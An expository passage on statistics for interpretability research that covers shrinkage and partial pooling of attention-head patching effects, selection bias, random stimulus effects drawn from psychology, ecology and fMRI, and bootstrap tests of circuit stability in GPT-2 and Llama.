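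They tried the rule on 18 baseball players, using each player's first 45 turns at bat in 1970 to predict his batting average for the rest of the season. The rule moved each player's estimate 79% of the way to the group average. On the transformed scale they used, the total squared error fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the prediction improved for 15 of the 18 players. One of the other three was Roberto Clemente, an exceptional hitter. He had started at 0.400, the rule predicted 0.290, and he hit 0.346.

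As Clemente's case shows, the guarantee covers the total squared error, not the error for each quantity. According to Efron and Morris, when k quantities are estimated together, the expected squared error for one of them can be as much as k/4 times that of its raw measurement. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that is a factor of 36. The risk is greatest when one true value lies far from all the others, as the effect of an important head may.

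### Why a standard sweep keeps its ranking

Efron and Morris also analysed infection rates in 36 cities in El Salvador, where the number of people tested varied widely. The city with the highest raw rate had a very large standard error, and shrinkage moved it from first place to twelfth. They point out that rankings don't change this way when the variances are equal.

In a standard patching sweep, the variances are close to equal because the researcher tests every head on the same prompts. If s is also the same for every head, then so is w, and all the estimates move toward μ by the same proportion. The ranking doesn't change, so the top ten heads stay the same and heads A and B cannot switch order.

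Partial pooling can still change which heads pass a threshold. With μ = 0.05 and w = 0.76, a partially pooled effect above 0.10 corresponds to a raw effect above 0.116, so heads with raw effects between 0.10 and 0.116 no longer pass. Raising the threshold on the raw effects to 0.116 would select the same heads.

Noise differs somewhat between heads. One head might have an effect of 1 on every tenth prompt and 0 on the rest, which gives an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.30. Another might have an effect close to 0.10 on every prompt. Franco and colleagues' finding that circuits depend on sentence format makes heads like the first plausible. The first head's estimate should shrink more, but the usual lme4 model won't do this because it has one residual variance for all heads. The analyst would have to fit a separate variance for each head. Even then, with 50 prompts, the estimates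 would be 0.09 and 0.10, so only heads with nearly equal estimates would change rank.

Partial pooling usually leaves estimates for individual prompts unchanged, because a single prompt pair has almost no measurement error and w is therefore about 1. Estimates for templates can shrink more. In the worked example with a standard deviation of 0.10 between templates and 0.20 between prompts, a template with four prompts in one run has a weight of one half. The five training runs in that example have 200 prompts each and a weight of 0.98, so pooling would move the lowest run average only from −0.030 to −0.027. Partial pooling matters for units with little data, but patching studies tend to have plenty of data on each of a few models.

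### Selection bias in the top-ranked head

The estimate for the top-ranked head in a sweep is usually too high, partly by chance. If all 144 heads had the same true effect of 0.05, with s = 0.4, 50 prompts each and independent errors, the highest estimate would still average about 0.20. *Inference conditional on selection* (Neufeld, Perry and Witten, 2026) reviews this problem, known as the winner's curse. In its simulations, an ordinary 90% interval for the winning candidate contained the true value in 88.8% of datasets when the signal was strong, 77.9% when it was moderate and less than 1% when there was no signal.

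Widening the intervals to allow for the number of candidates, as the Bonferroni correction does, solves only part of the problem. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a case in which one candidate was truly better than the rest. The corrected 90% intervals contained the true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the selected candidate was not the best one.

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, propose partial pooling instead of classical corrections. Classical corrections widen the intervals without changing the estimates, whereas partial pooling moves the estimates toward each other. It moves them most when the data show little real variation between groups, which is when false findings are most likely. For two units with equal noise, pooling multiplies the z-score of their difference (the difference divided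 by its standard error) by the square root of w, the weight given to each unit's own data. To reach 1.96 after pooling, the raw z-score must be 2.25 if w is 0.76, and 4.0 if w is 0.24.

They tested the argument on simulated data modelled on a study of exam coaching in eight schools. When the true effects varied little compared with the noise, separate estimates for each school gave at least one statistically significant difference between schools in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. With partial pooling, the figures were 5% and 89%. When the true effects varied twice as much, the share of significant differences with the right sign was 86% without pooling and 96% with it. Partial pooling also found fewer differences, with only 3% of comparisons significant, against 12% without it.

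The argument is weaker for head sweeps, for two reasons. First, Gelman and colleagues' formula covers differences between groups, but circuit studies often test whether a head has any effect at all. If μ is above zero, partial pooling pulls the estimate for a head with no effect up toward μ. Second, a head sweep looks more like genetics than like the eight schools example. Gelman and colleagues assume that effects in social science are rarely zero, and they concede that methods for controlling the false discovery rate (the expected share of false findings among all findings) suit fields like genetics, where a few effects are real and a vast number are zero.

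The more common remedy in interpretability is held-out evaluation, in which the researcher chooses heads on one set of prompts and measures their effects on another. Neufeld and colleagues show that ordinary intervals are then valid, however informally the heads were chosen, provided the two sets are independent. But the prompts used for selection contribute nothing to the final estimate. This hardly matters when a template can easily generate more prompts, but it would be a serious loss if the researcher had to set aside five of ten training runs.

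Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, applied this remedy to GPT-2 small. The model had to complete a repeated list of four words while one head's output was set to zero. Huang chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 prompts and tested them on 100 others. Ablating these heads lowered the log probability of the right word on the second set by an average of 0.412, compared with 0.029 for random sets of five heads. The effects of all 144 heads had a rank correlation of 0.974 between the two halves. An ordinary correlation between two such halves estimates w for one half. If we use the rank correlation as a rough substitute, partial pooling would have moved Huang's estimates only about 3% of the way to the mean, and selection bias was already small.

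Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how far reinforcement learning had shifted a model's activations along the direction that separates its "thinking" mode from its normal one. Estimating the direction and the shift from the same problems would have biased the result upward, because the two estimates would have shared sampling noise. They therefore used cross-fitting, estimating the direction on even-numbered problems and the shift on odd-numbered ones, then swapping the sets so that every problem contributed to both estimates. No result changed by more than 0.01, and the largest shift was 0.56.

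Neither shrinkage nor held-out prompts can reveal or correct an error that affects every prompt alike. Huang found existing code that was meant to switch off one head but instead removed a slice of the combined output of all the heads in a layer. None of the top five heads identified by that code were among the top five identified by the corrected code.

### When most heads do almost nothing

The derivation of w did not assume normality, so w is the best single weight for any distribution of true effects. But using a single weight for all heads is the best possible rule only if the true effects and the noise are both normal, and head effects often look far from normal. When *Representations in Motion* (2026) patched heads one at a time, most had little or no effect on the model's answer, and a few in the middle layers had a large one. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026)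 compared full patching with a faster approximation in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The two sets of effects had an ordinary correlation of 0.983 but a rank correlation of only 0.60, and their top 20 heads overlapped by 95%. This pattern would arise if a few heads had large effects and the many others had effects near zero, ordered mostly by noise.

Effects are sparser on some tasks than on others. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) fitted a multiplier between 0 and 1 to each head's output. Using these multipliers, they classed 63% of heads in Llama 3 models as irrelevant to a syntax task, 65% as irrelevant to commonsense questions and 39% as irrelevant to mathematics, where more than half of the heads helped.

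When only a few heads have an effect, a model that assumes normally distributed effects shrinks the estimates for those heads too much and the estimates for the rest too little. In an invented example, six of 144 heads have a true effect of 0.5 and the other 138 have none, so the mean is 0.02 and t is again 0.1. With s = 0.4 and 20 prompts per head, the standard error is 0.09 and w is 0.56. A head with a raw average of 0.50 shrinks to 0.29, although it lies more than five standard errors from zero and is almost certainly one of the six. A head with a raw average of 0.20 shrinks only to 0.12, although one or two of the 138 heads with no effect will reach 0.20 by chance.

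Efron and Morris ran into the same problem with Clemente and proposed a cap on how far any estimate may move. One version of the cap predicted 0.334 for Clemente, close to the actual 0.346, and reduced the total error. But it worsened the prediction for Thurman Munson, who started at 0.178 and went on to hit 0.316. Munson's poor start was bad luck, and the cap applies whether or not a player's start was luck. A stricter version gave a larger total error than no cap.

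A more general solution is to replace the normal distribution. A heavy-tailed distribution, such as Student's t with few degrees of freedom, allows for occasional extreme values, so estimates far from the centre shrink by a smaller proportion. A spike-and-slab prior mixes a narrow distribution at zero (the spike), for heads that do almost nothing, with a wide one (the slab) for the rest. The data determine the share of heads in each group and the probability that a given head belongs to the slab. If the slab has a standard deviation of 0.5, w for a head that clearly belongs to it is 0.97, so a raw average of 0.50 would stay close to 0.50. A head at 0.20 would shrink almost to zero if large effects turned out to be rare and mostly well above 0.20. The horseshoe prior has a similar effect, but it gives each head its own scale instead of using two groups.

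Such priors need many units. With 144 heads, an analyst can see whether a few differ sharply from the rest. Ten training runs give little evidence about whether one run in fifty is extreme, so the choice of prior would largely determine the answer. If the noise is normal and equal for all heads, no prior changes the ranking, because a head with a higher raw average always gets a higher estimate. A sparse prior still changes the estimated sizes of the effects and which of them pass a threshold.

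### Whether heads and models are exchangeable

Partial pooling assumes that the units are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing the data, the researcher has no reason to expect a larger effect from one unit than from another. Heads are not exchangeable when layer is left out of the model, because a head's layer helps predict its effect. Four of Huang's five heads were in the first two layers and the fifth was in the last, while the important heads in *Representations in Motion* were in the middle layers. Researchers usually deal with this by adding what they know about the units as a fixed effect. Gelman and colleagues explain that each estimate then moves toward the value the regression predicts for units of that kind, instead of toward a common mean. With layer in the model, heads need to be exchangeable only within a layer. Huang did something similar by comparing the five chosen heads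 with random heads from the same layers, and the random heads had an average effect of 0.051.

Heads that compensate for one another are harder to allow for. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) reports that patching a single head often failed to change the model's answer, because similar heads and backup mechanisms counteracted the patch. The study therefore searched for a set of heads to patch together, with a penalty to keep the set small. Nam and colleagues refitted their multipliers with ten random seeds. Across all tasks, 84% of heads helped or hindered in at least one fit, but in the syntax task fewer than 2% helped in all ten. They conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task. If so, a head's effect depends on which other heads are active, and shrinking single-head estimates cannot recover a head's contribution when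 its backup masks it.

Training runs that differ only in their pretraining seed are exchangeable by construction, but models from different families are not, because researchers know of differences between them that might well affect the result. García Meixide and Ríos Insua (2026), in *Identification multiplicity across study designs*, discuss a parallel case, the pooling of many analyses of one causal question. They warn that a hand-built catalogue is not a random sample, even if it is large. The same is true of a collection of downloaded models. Nam and colleagues found nearly the same distribution of head roles in four Llama 3 models, but one of the four is a distilled version of another and a third is a fine-tuned version of the fourth, so their agreement is weak evidence about other families.

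A researcher can still pool such models without claiming they are a sample. Fairall and Glinnan (2026), in *Quasi-Bayesian Hierarchical Models*, treat pooling as a way to reduce error, which requires only that the quantities mean the same thing in every group. They multiply the strength of the pull toward the common mean by an adjustable factor and recommend reporting the estimates over a range of its values. Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Pati (2025), in *On Quantification of Borrowing of Information in Hierarchical Bayesian Models*, found that shrinking toward a shared mean gave lower error on average than shrinking toward zero, unless the true effects were almost uncorrelated.

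This weaker justification supports better estimates for the models in the study, but not a claim about models in general. Fairall and Glinnan do not estimate the common mean, because a small, fixed number of groups doesn't generally determine it. If a study covers four model families with a thousand prompts each, any reasonable amount of pooling will barely change the family estimates, so reporting the four effects separately loses almost nothing.

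## What happened when psychology, ecology and neuroscience adopted these models

Psychologists, ecologists and neuroscientists began asking decades ago how far a result generalizes beyond the words, ponds or animals in one experiment. When they changed their analyses to answer that question, the estimated effects usually stayed about the same, but the uncertainty grew, sometimes enough that a difference was no longer statistically significant.

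### Words and faces as samples

Suppose an experimenter times volunteers as they recognize ten nouns and ten verbs, and finds that they recognize the nouns faster. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni (2017), in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, describe a brain-imaging version of this experiment and offer two titles for the paper. The first lists the individual words, and the second refers to nouns and verbs in general. An analysis that treats the words as fixed effects supports only the first title, though almost every researcher would choose the second.

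Suppose, as an invented example, that nouns and verbs have the same average recognition time, but times for individual words vary with a standard deviation of 40 milliseconds. The difference between the averages of ten random nouns and ten random verbs then has a standard deviation of about 18 milliseconds. If there are enough volunteers to measure that difference with a standard error of 5 milliseconds, an analysis that allows only for variation between volunteers will wrongly show a significant difference between nouns and verbs in about 60% of such experiments. With four times as many volunteers, this rises to 79%. Repeating the experiment with the same words would reproduce the result, because those 20 words really do differ.

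The psychologist Herbert Clark made this argument in 1973, in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Edmund Coleman had made the same complaint nine years earlier. Software for mixed-effects models with crossed participants and words was not yet in general use, so Clark proposed combining two simpler tests. F₁ compares the squared effect with its variance across participants, and F₂ compares it with its variance across items, such as words. The combined statistic is

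min F′ = (F₁ × F₂)/(F₁ + F₂)

In an experiment of ordinary size, an F₁ of 8 and an F₂ of 5 are both significant, but the resulting min F′ of 3.1 is not. Its reciprocal is 1/F₁ + 1/F₂, so the formula in effect adds the squared standard errors from the two analyses. Both include the noise of single responses, so min F′ counts that noise twice. Forster and Dickinson confirmed by simulation in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976) that min F′ is very conservative when items differ little or participants respond to the treatment in much the same way. They also found that, in extreme cases, using F₁ or F₂ alone could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate.

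Psycholinguists settled on a compromise, usually accepting a result if F₁ and F₂ were both significant. According to Barr and colleagues, the *Journal of Memory and Language* at one time expected authors to report min F′, but never required it to be significant. Barr and colleagues simulated experiments like the noun-and-verb one, in which each item belongs to only one condition. F₁ alone gave false positives in 42% of experiments with 12 items and 34% of those with 24. Requiring both tests to be significant cut these rates to 6% and 8%, and min F′ kept them just below 5%. The convention therefore prevented most false positives on average, but its error rate still rose as effects varied more between participants and items. Raaijmakers et al. (1999), in *How to deal with "The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy"*, credited Clark with profoundly influencing how the field analysed data, but argued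 that many researchers had misunderstood his point.

Mixed-effects models replaced this pair of tests after 2008, but at first the change was not always an improvement. Barr and colleagues looked through 150 articles from the *Journal of Memory and Language* and found 20 that used such models. Six of the 20 didn't describe their random effects at all, six used only random intercepts without justifying the choice, and just three included every random slope that the design allowed. In their simulations, leaving out the slopes when every item appeared in both conditions led to false positives nearly half the time. The old F₁ test, which Clark had criticized for ignoring items, gave them only 14% to 18% of the time.

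Social psychologists had the same problem with photographs of people. In a typical study of implicit attitudes, participants respond to pictures of a few Black and a few White people, and researchers draw conclusions about the two groups. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012) wrote that researchers in the field seldom accounted for the sampling of stimuli, despite numerous warnings, and proposed mixed-effects models with crossed participants and stimuli as a general solution. Westfall and colleagues cite this work for the finding that ignoring stimulus variation often produces false positive rates above 50% under realistic conditions. That figure comes from simulated experiments. Converting it into a share of false findings in the literature would require knowing how much the stimuli vary and how many of the effects are real.

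### Ponds and neurons

Ecologists more often had too few independent treated units. Suppose a biologist heats one pond, leaves another alone and takes 50 water samples from each. The 100 samples compare the two ponds precisely, but any two ponds differ somewhat, so with only one heated pond the biologist can't tell whether heating caused the difference. Hurlbert (1984) named this mistake in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. Pseudoreplication means testing for a treatment effect when the experimenter has not replicated the treatment, however many samples there are, or when the replicates are not statistically independent.

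Hurlbert examined 176 experimental studies published since 1960 and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them. Many of the others used no statistical tests and so could not contain the error. *Pseudoreplication Revisited* (Heffner, Butler and Reilly, 1996) puts the number that used tests at 101, and 48% of these contained pseudoreplication. The rate was especially high in research on small mammals and sea-floor animals.

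This audit counted faulty tests, so it doesn't show how many of the conclusions were wrong. For studies with one pond per treatment, reanalyzing the data can't show that either. Any effect of the heating is mixed with the difference between the ponds, and a mixed-effects model can't separate the two. The only remedy is to heat more ponds, which is why Hurlbert's criticism was partly about design. Reviewers went on to use his criticism as a standard for judging manuscripts and research proposals. In *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*, Schank and Koehnle complain that few doctrines about method have had so much influence with so little critical scrutiny.

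In neuroscience, the usual groups are animals, with many cells measured in each. In *A solution to dependency*, Aarts, Verhage and colleagues (2014) reviewed 314 papers from five leading journals and found that 53% contained nested data of this kind. Conventional methods such as the *t* test assume that observations are independent, but two neurons from the same mouse are not.

If each animal supplies 20 neurons and the intraclass correlation is 0.2, the design effect is 4.8. A test that treats the neurons as independent then uses a standard error that is too small by a factor of 2.2, and its false positive rate is about 37% instead of 5%. These figures apply when all the neurons from an animal belong to the same condition, as when a study compares mutant mice with normal ones. If every animal contributes to both conditions, only variation between animals in their response to the treatment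 matters. The 53% is therefore the share of papers in which the problem could arise, and how badly it affected each paper depended on the design, the analysis and the correlation between cells.

### Faces in the brain scanner

Westfall and colleagues reviewed experiments that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) and also reanalysed real data. fMRI records changes in blood flow while people in a scanner perform a task, such as looking at pictures or reading words. Researchers in this field had treated participants as a random effect for at least 15 years. Westfall and colleagues judged that 63 of 100 randomly sampled experiments used several stimuli and drew conclusions meant to apply to other stimuli. Apart from methodological papers, they knew of no fMRI study that had modelled stimuli and participants as crossed random effects.

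Their main example was the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain that hundreds of studies have linked to emotion. They used scans of 111 people who had viewed ten angry faces, ten fearful faces and three simple shapes. When the model treated participants as random effects and the faces and shapes as fixed, the amygdala responded more to faces than to shapes, with a *z*-score of 26, and more to angry faces than to fearful ones, with a *z*-score of 3.3. When the model treated the faces and shapes as random too, the *z*-scores fell to 2.8 and 0.7, though the average responses barely changed. The difference between faces and shapes remained fairly clear, but there was no longer good evidence that the amygdala responds differently to angry and fearful faces.

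When the analysis accounted for variation between individual stimuli, the number of brain regions, out of 100, with a significant difference between faces and shapes (at a threshold of *z* = 3) fell from 59 to 2. For angry and fearful faces, it fell from 27 to none. The fusiform face area, a region named for its response to faces, was no longer significant, although its *z* had been 31. Its responses varied so much from one face to another that 20 faces were too few to show that it responds differently to faces and shapes in general. The ranking of regions was more stable, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the two analyses over the datasets studied.

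Other tasks showed much smaller changes:

| Comparison | Stimuli | *z* with stimuli fixed | *z* with stimuli random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amygdala: faces against shapes | 20 faces, 3 shapes | 26 | 2.8 |
| Amygdala: angry against fearful faces | 10 of each | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Whole brain: language task | the same 6 for nearly everyone | 4.83 | 2.67 |
| Whole brain: mental arithmetic | drawn from over 7,000 problems | 8.47 | 8.12 |
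| Whole brain: negative against neutral pictures | 60 per person, from a set of 120 | 2.77 | 2.30 |

The whole-brain figures are averages of absolute values over regions. The language and arithmetic tasks are the most informative to compare because they come from the same experiment. The *z* fell by 45% for the language task and by 4% for the arithmetic task, where participants mostly saw different problems.

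For simpler designs, Westfall and colleagues give an approximate formula for how much an analysis with fixed stimuli exaggerates *z*. Let *n* be the number of participants and *m* the number of stimuli, and let P, S and E be the variances due to participants, stimuli and error:

exaggeration of *z* ≈ √[(E + mP + nS)/(E + mP + S)]

If P = 1, S = 1 and E = 10, then with 100 participants and 20 stimuli, *z* is about twice as large as it should be. Adding participants makes the exaggeration worse, so that with 400 participants and still 20 stimuli, *z* is 3.7 times as large as it should be. Adding stimuli reduces the exaggeration, to 1.4 times with 100 participants and 80 stimuli.

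The amygdala result is close to a worst case, because 111 participants is unusually many for 20 faces. The correction would matter less in a typical study, which scans fewer people. In simulations with moderate variation between stimuli, it reduced *z* by 67% with 64 participants and 16 stimuli, but by only 17% with 16 participants and 64 stimuli. Some of the reanalysed experiments also showed everyone the stimuli in the same order. Any effect of order would then look like a difference between stimuli, so the correction may have been too severe. There is little doubt about the direction of the change, however. With 16 stimuli, the standard analysis gave false positives in up to 65% of simulated experiments at the 5% level.

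Westfall and colleagues treat stimuli as random if other stimuli would have served the purpose equally well, even if nobody picked them at random. The digits in a study that uses all ten are fixed effects, because there is no wider population to generalize to. Doses of a drug are also fixed effects, because they are points on a scale. The standard analysis is also correct if each participant sees a completely different set of stimuli, because variation between stimuli then becomes part of the variation between participants. Six of the 100 sampled experiments had that design.

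### The dispute over the maximal model

Barr and colleagues recommend a maximal model, which includes every random slope that the design allows. Matuschek and colleagues measured how much such a model can reduce statistical power, the probability of detecting a real effect.

Matuschek and colleagues simulated experiments in which 50 people responded to 20 items in two conditions, with a true difference of 25 milliseconds between the conditions. When the difference was the same for every person and item, so that random slopes were unnecessary, the maximal model detected it in 36.4% of experiments and a model with only random intercepts detected it in 45.5%. The maximal model was stricter than intended, with a false positive rate of 3.0% instead of 5%, while the random-intercept model's rate was 5.1%.

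Barr and colleagues had also tested this situation, the least favourable for their recommendation, and considered the loss of power minor. They were more concerned about what happens when slopes do vary. In their experiments with 24 items, the model with only random intercepts appeared to have 93% power, compared with 61% for the maximal model, but this advantage came from a false positive rate above 5%. After they adjusted both models to a true 5% rate, the intercepts-only model had 53% power and the maximal model had 59%.

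The two sets of simulations are compatible, and much of the disagreement comes from how much the teams assumed slopes typically vary. Barr and colleagues drew the variance of the slopes from the same range as the residual variance, which makes it dangerous to leave slopes out. In Matuschek and colleagues' simulations, the residual standard deviation was 300 milliseconds and that of the slopes never exceeded 120. The variance of each set of slopes was therefore at most 16% of the residual variance, which often makes the slopes hard to detect.

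Matuschek and colleagues start from the maximal model rather than dropping slopes by default. They remove terms until removing another would significantly worsen the fit, at a deliberately lenient significance level of 20%. In the 50-person design, this increased power when the standard deviation of the slopes was below about 40 milliseconds. With 30 people and ten items, the gain was larger and extended to about 90 milliseconds. The false positive rate rose somewhat above 5%, but not substantially above the maximal model's highest rate.

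Barr and colleagues had tried many such procedures and found that the results depended on the order of the steps. Starting with a simple model and testing slopes in an arbitrary order often left out slopes that mattered, especially with only 12 items. Starting with the maximal model and removing terms worked reasonably well, but it gained so little power that they saw no reason to accept the extra uncertainty. Their position seems safer when a study has one main hypothesis and the relevant slopes can plausibly vary. The case for simplification is stronger in experiments with several interacting treatments.

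### Groups with fewer than five levels

Ecologists often have only three or four sites, and a common rule is to treat a factor with fewer than five levels as fixed. Oberpriller, de Souza Leite and Pichler (2022), in *Fixed or random?*, note that the recommended minimum for a random effect is five to eight levels in ecology, 10 to 20 in psychology and 30 to 50 in sociology. They knew of no systematic study of error rates and power that supported any of these numbers.

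The variance between groups is hard to estimate from only a few groups. If the group averages happen to differ less than the noise within groups would be expected to produce, the estimate is exactly zero, because software does not allow negative variances. Statisticians call this a singular fit, and the analysis then proceeds as if the groups did not differ. If real differences between groups make the variance of the group averages three times what noise alone would produce, the estimate will still be zero about 4% of the time with ten groups and about 28% of the time with three.

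Gomes (2022), in *Should I use fixed effects or random effects*, asked whether having few sites matters to someone interested only in the fixed effects. The simulations had 3, 5 or 10 sites and 30, 60 or 120 observations, with 10,000 datasets for each combination. On average, the models underestimated the variance between sites. This bias was larger, and singular fits were more common, with fewer sites and smaller datasets. The slopes for the ecological predictors, however, were unbiased and about as accurate with three sites as with ten. With 30 observations, their 95% intervals contained the true value somewhat too rarely, and treating site as a fixed effect did better, but the shortfall didn't depend much on the number of sites.

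Gomes simulated sites that differ only in their overall level. Oberpriller and colleagues also simulated the harder case, where the effect itself differs between groups. They imagined measuring how plant height changes with temperature on two to eight mountains, with about 200 plants on each, and simulated 5,000 datasets for each number of mountains. When all mountains shared one temperature effect, the choice between fixed and random effects made almost no difference, which agrees with Gomes's results.

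When the temperature effect varied between mountains, the choice mattered much more. An analysis that ignored the mountains gave false positives in about 20% of datasets when the variation was smaller and about 80% when it was larger. With the smaller variation, the correct mixed-effects model had a false-positive rate of about 10% when its fit was singular. When the fit was not singular, the model was overcautious, and its false-positive rate rose from 1% with two mountains to 3% with eight. Discarding the singular fits did not fix the variance estimates, because the remaining ones were too high on average.

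Oberpriller and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the mixed-effects model, however few groups there are. If the fit is singular, they recommend first dropping the correlation between random intercepts and slopes, and if it is still singular, switching to a model with the groups as fixed effects. That switch made the false positive rate similar to that of non-singular fits. Their fixed-effects model estimates a separate temperature effect for each mountain, then uses a bootstrap to obtain the average effect and its standard error for the wider population, not just the mountains studied. Adding the mountains as fixed effects and using the usual standard error would not have the same result. For new studies, they advise at least eight groups, since having more than that hardly affected the error rate.

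They agree with Barr and colleagues about the maximal model, for a practical reason. Some analysts try several analyses and report the one that works, and a conservative method offsets some of the damage.

### How far the argument goes

Tal Yarkoni, who co-wrote the brain-imaging study, later extended its reasoning to everything an experimenter holds constant. *The Generalizability Crisis* (*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, 2022) argues that psychologists state broad hypotheses but test them with models in which little except the participants can vary. An experiment usually uses only one of many equally suitable tasks, sets of instructions and laboratories. Yarkoni's main example is a large replication of verbal overshadowing, the finding that people who describe a face are later worse at recognizing it. Many laboratories took part, but they all showed the same video of a robbery. When Yarkoni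 added assumed variation between videos to the model, the interval for the effect widened, and with enough assumed variation it included zero.

The psychologist Daniël Lakens objects that Yarkoni's argument treats science as generalizing from random samples. In Lakens's account, researchers derive a prediction from a theory, test it under stated conditions, and then learn where it fails by testing it under others, so they don't need one interval that covers every setting in advance. Yarkoni's calculation also depends on a guess about how much videos differ, which can't be estimated from one video. The guess weakens the calculation as a correction to the published estimate, but it doesn't make the published interval valid for other videos. On either view, the useful next experiment would use more videos.

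Several of these conditions also hold in interpretability. Researchers usually run every model on the same prompts, and they have thousands of prompts but rarely more than ten training runs, an imbalance like that of 111 people looking at 20 faces. A patching effect corresponds to a random slope on the raw outputs, so the example of mountains with different temperature effects is a better guide than Gomes's more reassuring simulations. Researchers can easily write new templates, much as the arithmetic task drew on thousands of problems. Pretraining seeds, like ponds, are harder to add, and comparing two recipes with one training run of each has the same flaw as heating a single pond.

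## Resampling experiments on circuits

Westfall and colleagues could reanalyse old brain scans because the data contained a response to every face, but a published circuit is a single object, usually without an error bar. Researchers test how reliable it is by repeating the search on other prompts and comparing the resulting circuits.

### Repeating the search on 100 datasets

Méloux and colleagues did this for circuits made of edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another component's input. GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them. An edge's exact score for one prompt pair is the change in the model's output when only that edge carries its value from the corrupted prompt. Computing exact scores requires a separate patched run for every edge and every pair, so most researchers use a gradient approximation called edge attribution patching. It multiplies the change in the edge's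 activation by the slope of the output with respect to that activation. This scores all the edges with two forward passes and one backward pass, but it approximates the output as a linear function of each activation. A refined version averages the slope over several inputs between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. The search then averages each edge's scores over the dataset and keeps a connected set of edges with large averages.

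The study used three tasks: indirect-object identification, subject-verb agreement (choosing the verb form that fits a singular or plural noun) and greater-than (completing "from the year 1345 to the year 13" with a number above 45). The models were GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version. For each task and model, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap datasets and ran the whole search on each. They also ran it on fresh datasets from the same source and on paraphrased prompts, except for subject-verb agreement, where the prompts were too simple to paraphrase.

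The resampling experiments compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The index ranges from 0 for no shared edges to 1 for identical circuits. The experiments also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

| Task | Model | Overlap, bootstrap | Overlap, fresh datasets | Overlap, paraphrases | Circuit error, bootstrap |
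|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | Llama | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Greater-than | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object | Llama | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Indirect object | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.11 |
| Subject-verb | Llama | 0.66 | 0.80 | – | 0.80 |
| Subject-verb | Llama, instruction-tuned | 0.69 | 0.77 | – | 0.75 |
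| Subject-verb | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 0.08 |
| Average | | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.44 |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism is more robust to changes of wording than the individual edges are to sampling noise. The table supports this only weakly, because two bootstrap samples should differ about as much as two fresh samples of the same size. The gap between 0.56 and 0.79 therefore probably comes from some other difference between the datasets, such as their size. The circuit errors also suggest such a difference. For Llama on the indirect-object task, the error was 0.66 with bootstrap datasets and 0.15 with fresh ones, a larger change than resampling alone should cause.

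Several of the Llama circuits also explain the model poorly. Their errors are 0.66 to 0.80, so they reproduce the model's answer on only a fifth to a third of the prompts. Their instability is a good reason to distrust them, but weak evidence about circuits with low error. The GPT-2 circuits had errors of about 0.1, and they overlapped more than the Llama circuits did on both tasks in the table.

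### What an overlap of 0.56 means

If two circuits have k edges each and share m of them, the Jaccard index is

J = m/(2k − m)

The denominator includes the unshared edges from both circuits, so the index is lower than the proportion of each circuit's edges that are shared. For two circuits of equal size, an index of 0.56 means that they share about 72% of their edges, and an index of 0.33 means that they share half.

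Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two ten-edge circuits that share nine edges have an index of 9/11, or 0.82, and two that share eight have an index of 0.67. A ten-edge circuit can therefore pass only if it usually changes by no more than one edge, while a hundred-edge circuit can change by 11 edges and still pass. Many of the circuits in the study had fewer than 30 edges. The only one that passed under bootstrap resampling was GPT-2's circuit for subject-verb agreement, which has a single edge.

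A circuit can also fail the test even when most of its edges never change. Suppose a search keeps 20 edges, of which 14 score far above the cutoff and the other six come from a group of 12 with nearly equal scores. Two searches will share the 14 and, on average, three of the other six. They then have 17 edges in common out of the 23 found by either search, for an index of about 0.74. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that an index weighted by importance might reveal a stable core. Reporting how often each edge appears would show such a core directly.

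### Spread across prompts and error in the mean

Resampling can change a circuit only if it changes the average scores, so the circuit's stability depends on how precise those averages are. For GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for every edge on two of the tasks. The standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often close to half the mean, and with the gradient approximation it often exceeded the mean. They describe the causal effect of an edge as a volatile random variable and the signal-to-noise ratio as low.

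Those figures describe single prompts, but the search uses an average over many. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 0.5/√100, or 5% of the mean. Even if the standard deviation is 1.5 times the mean, the standard error is only 15%. But prompts that share a template are not independent. With ten prompts from each of ten templates and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8, which raises the standard error in the first case from 5% to 8.4% of the mean.

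Errors of this size leave little doubt about which edges matter most, but they can easily reverse the order of two edges with similar scores. If two edges have true scores of 1.00 and 0.90 and independent errors, the weaker edge will come out ahead in about 7% of 100-prompt samples when each edge's standard deviation across prompts is half its mean, and in 31% when it is 1.5 times its mean. A search that chooses between many such edges will return a somewhat different circuit for each new sample.

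If sampling error causes much of the instability, more data should reduce it. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) tested this on image classifiers and found that the overlap between circuits from repeated searches rose steadily with dataset size. *Certified Circuits* (2026) instead aims to guarantee that adding or removing a limited number of examples will not change a circuit.

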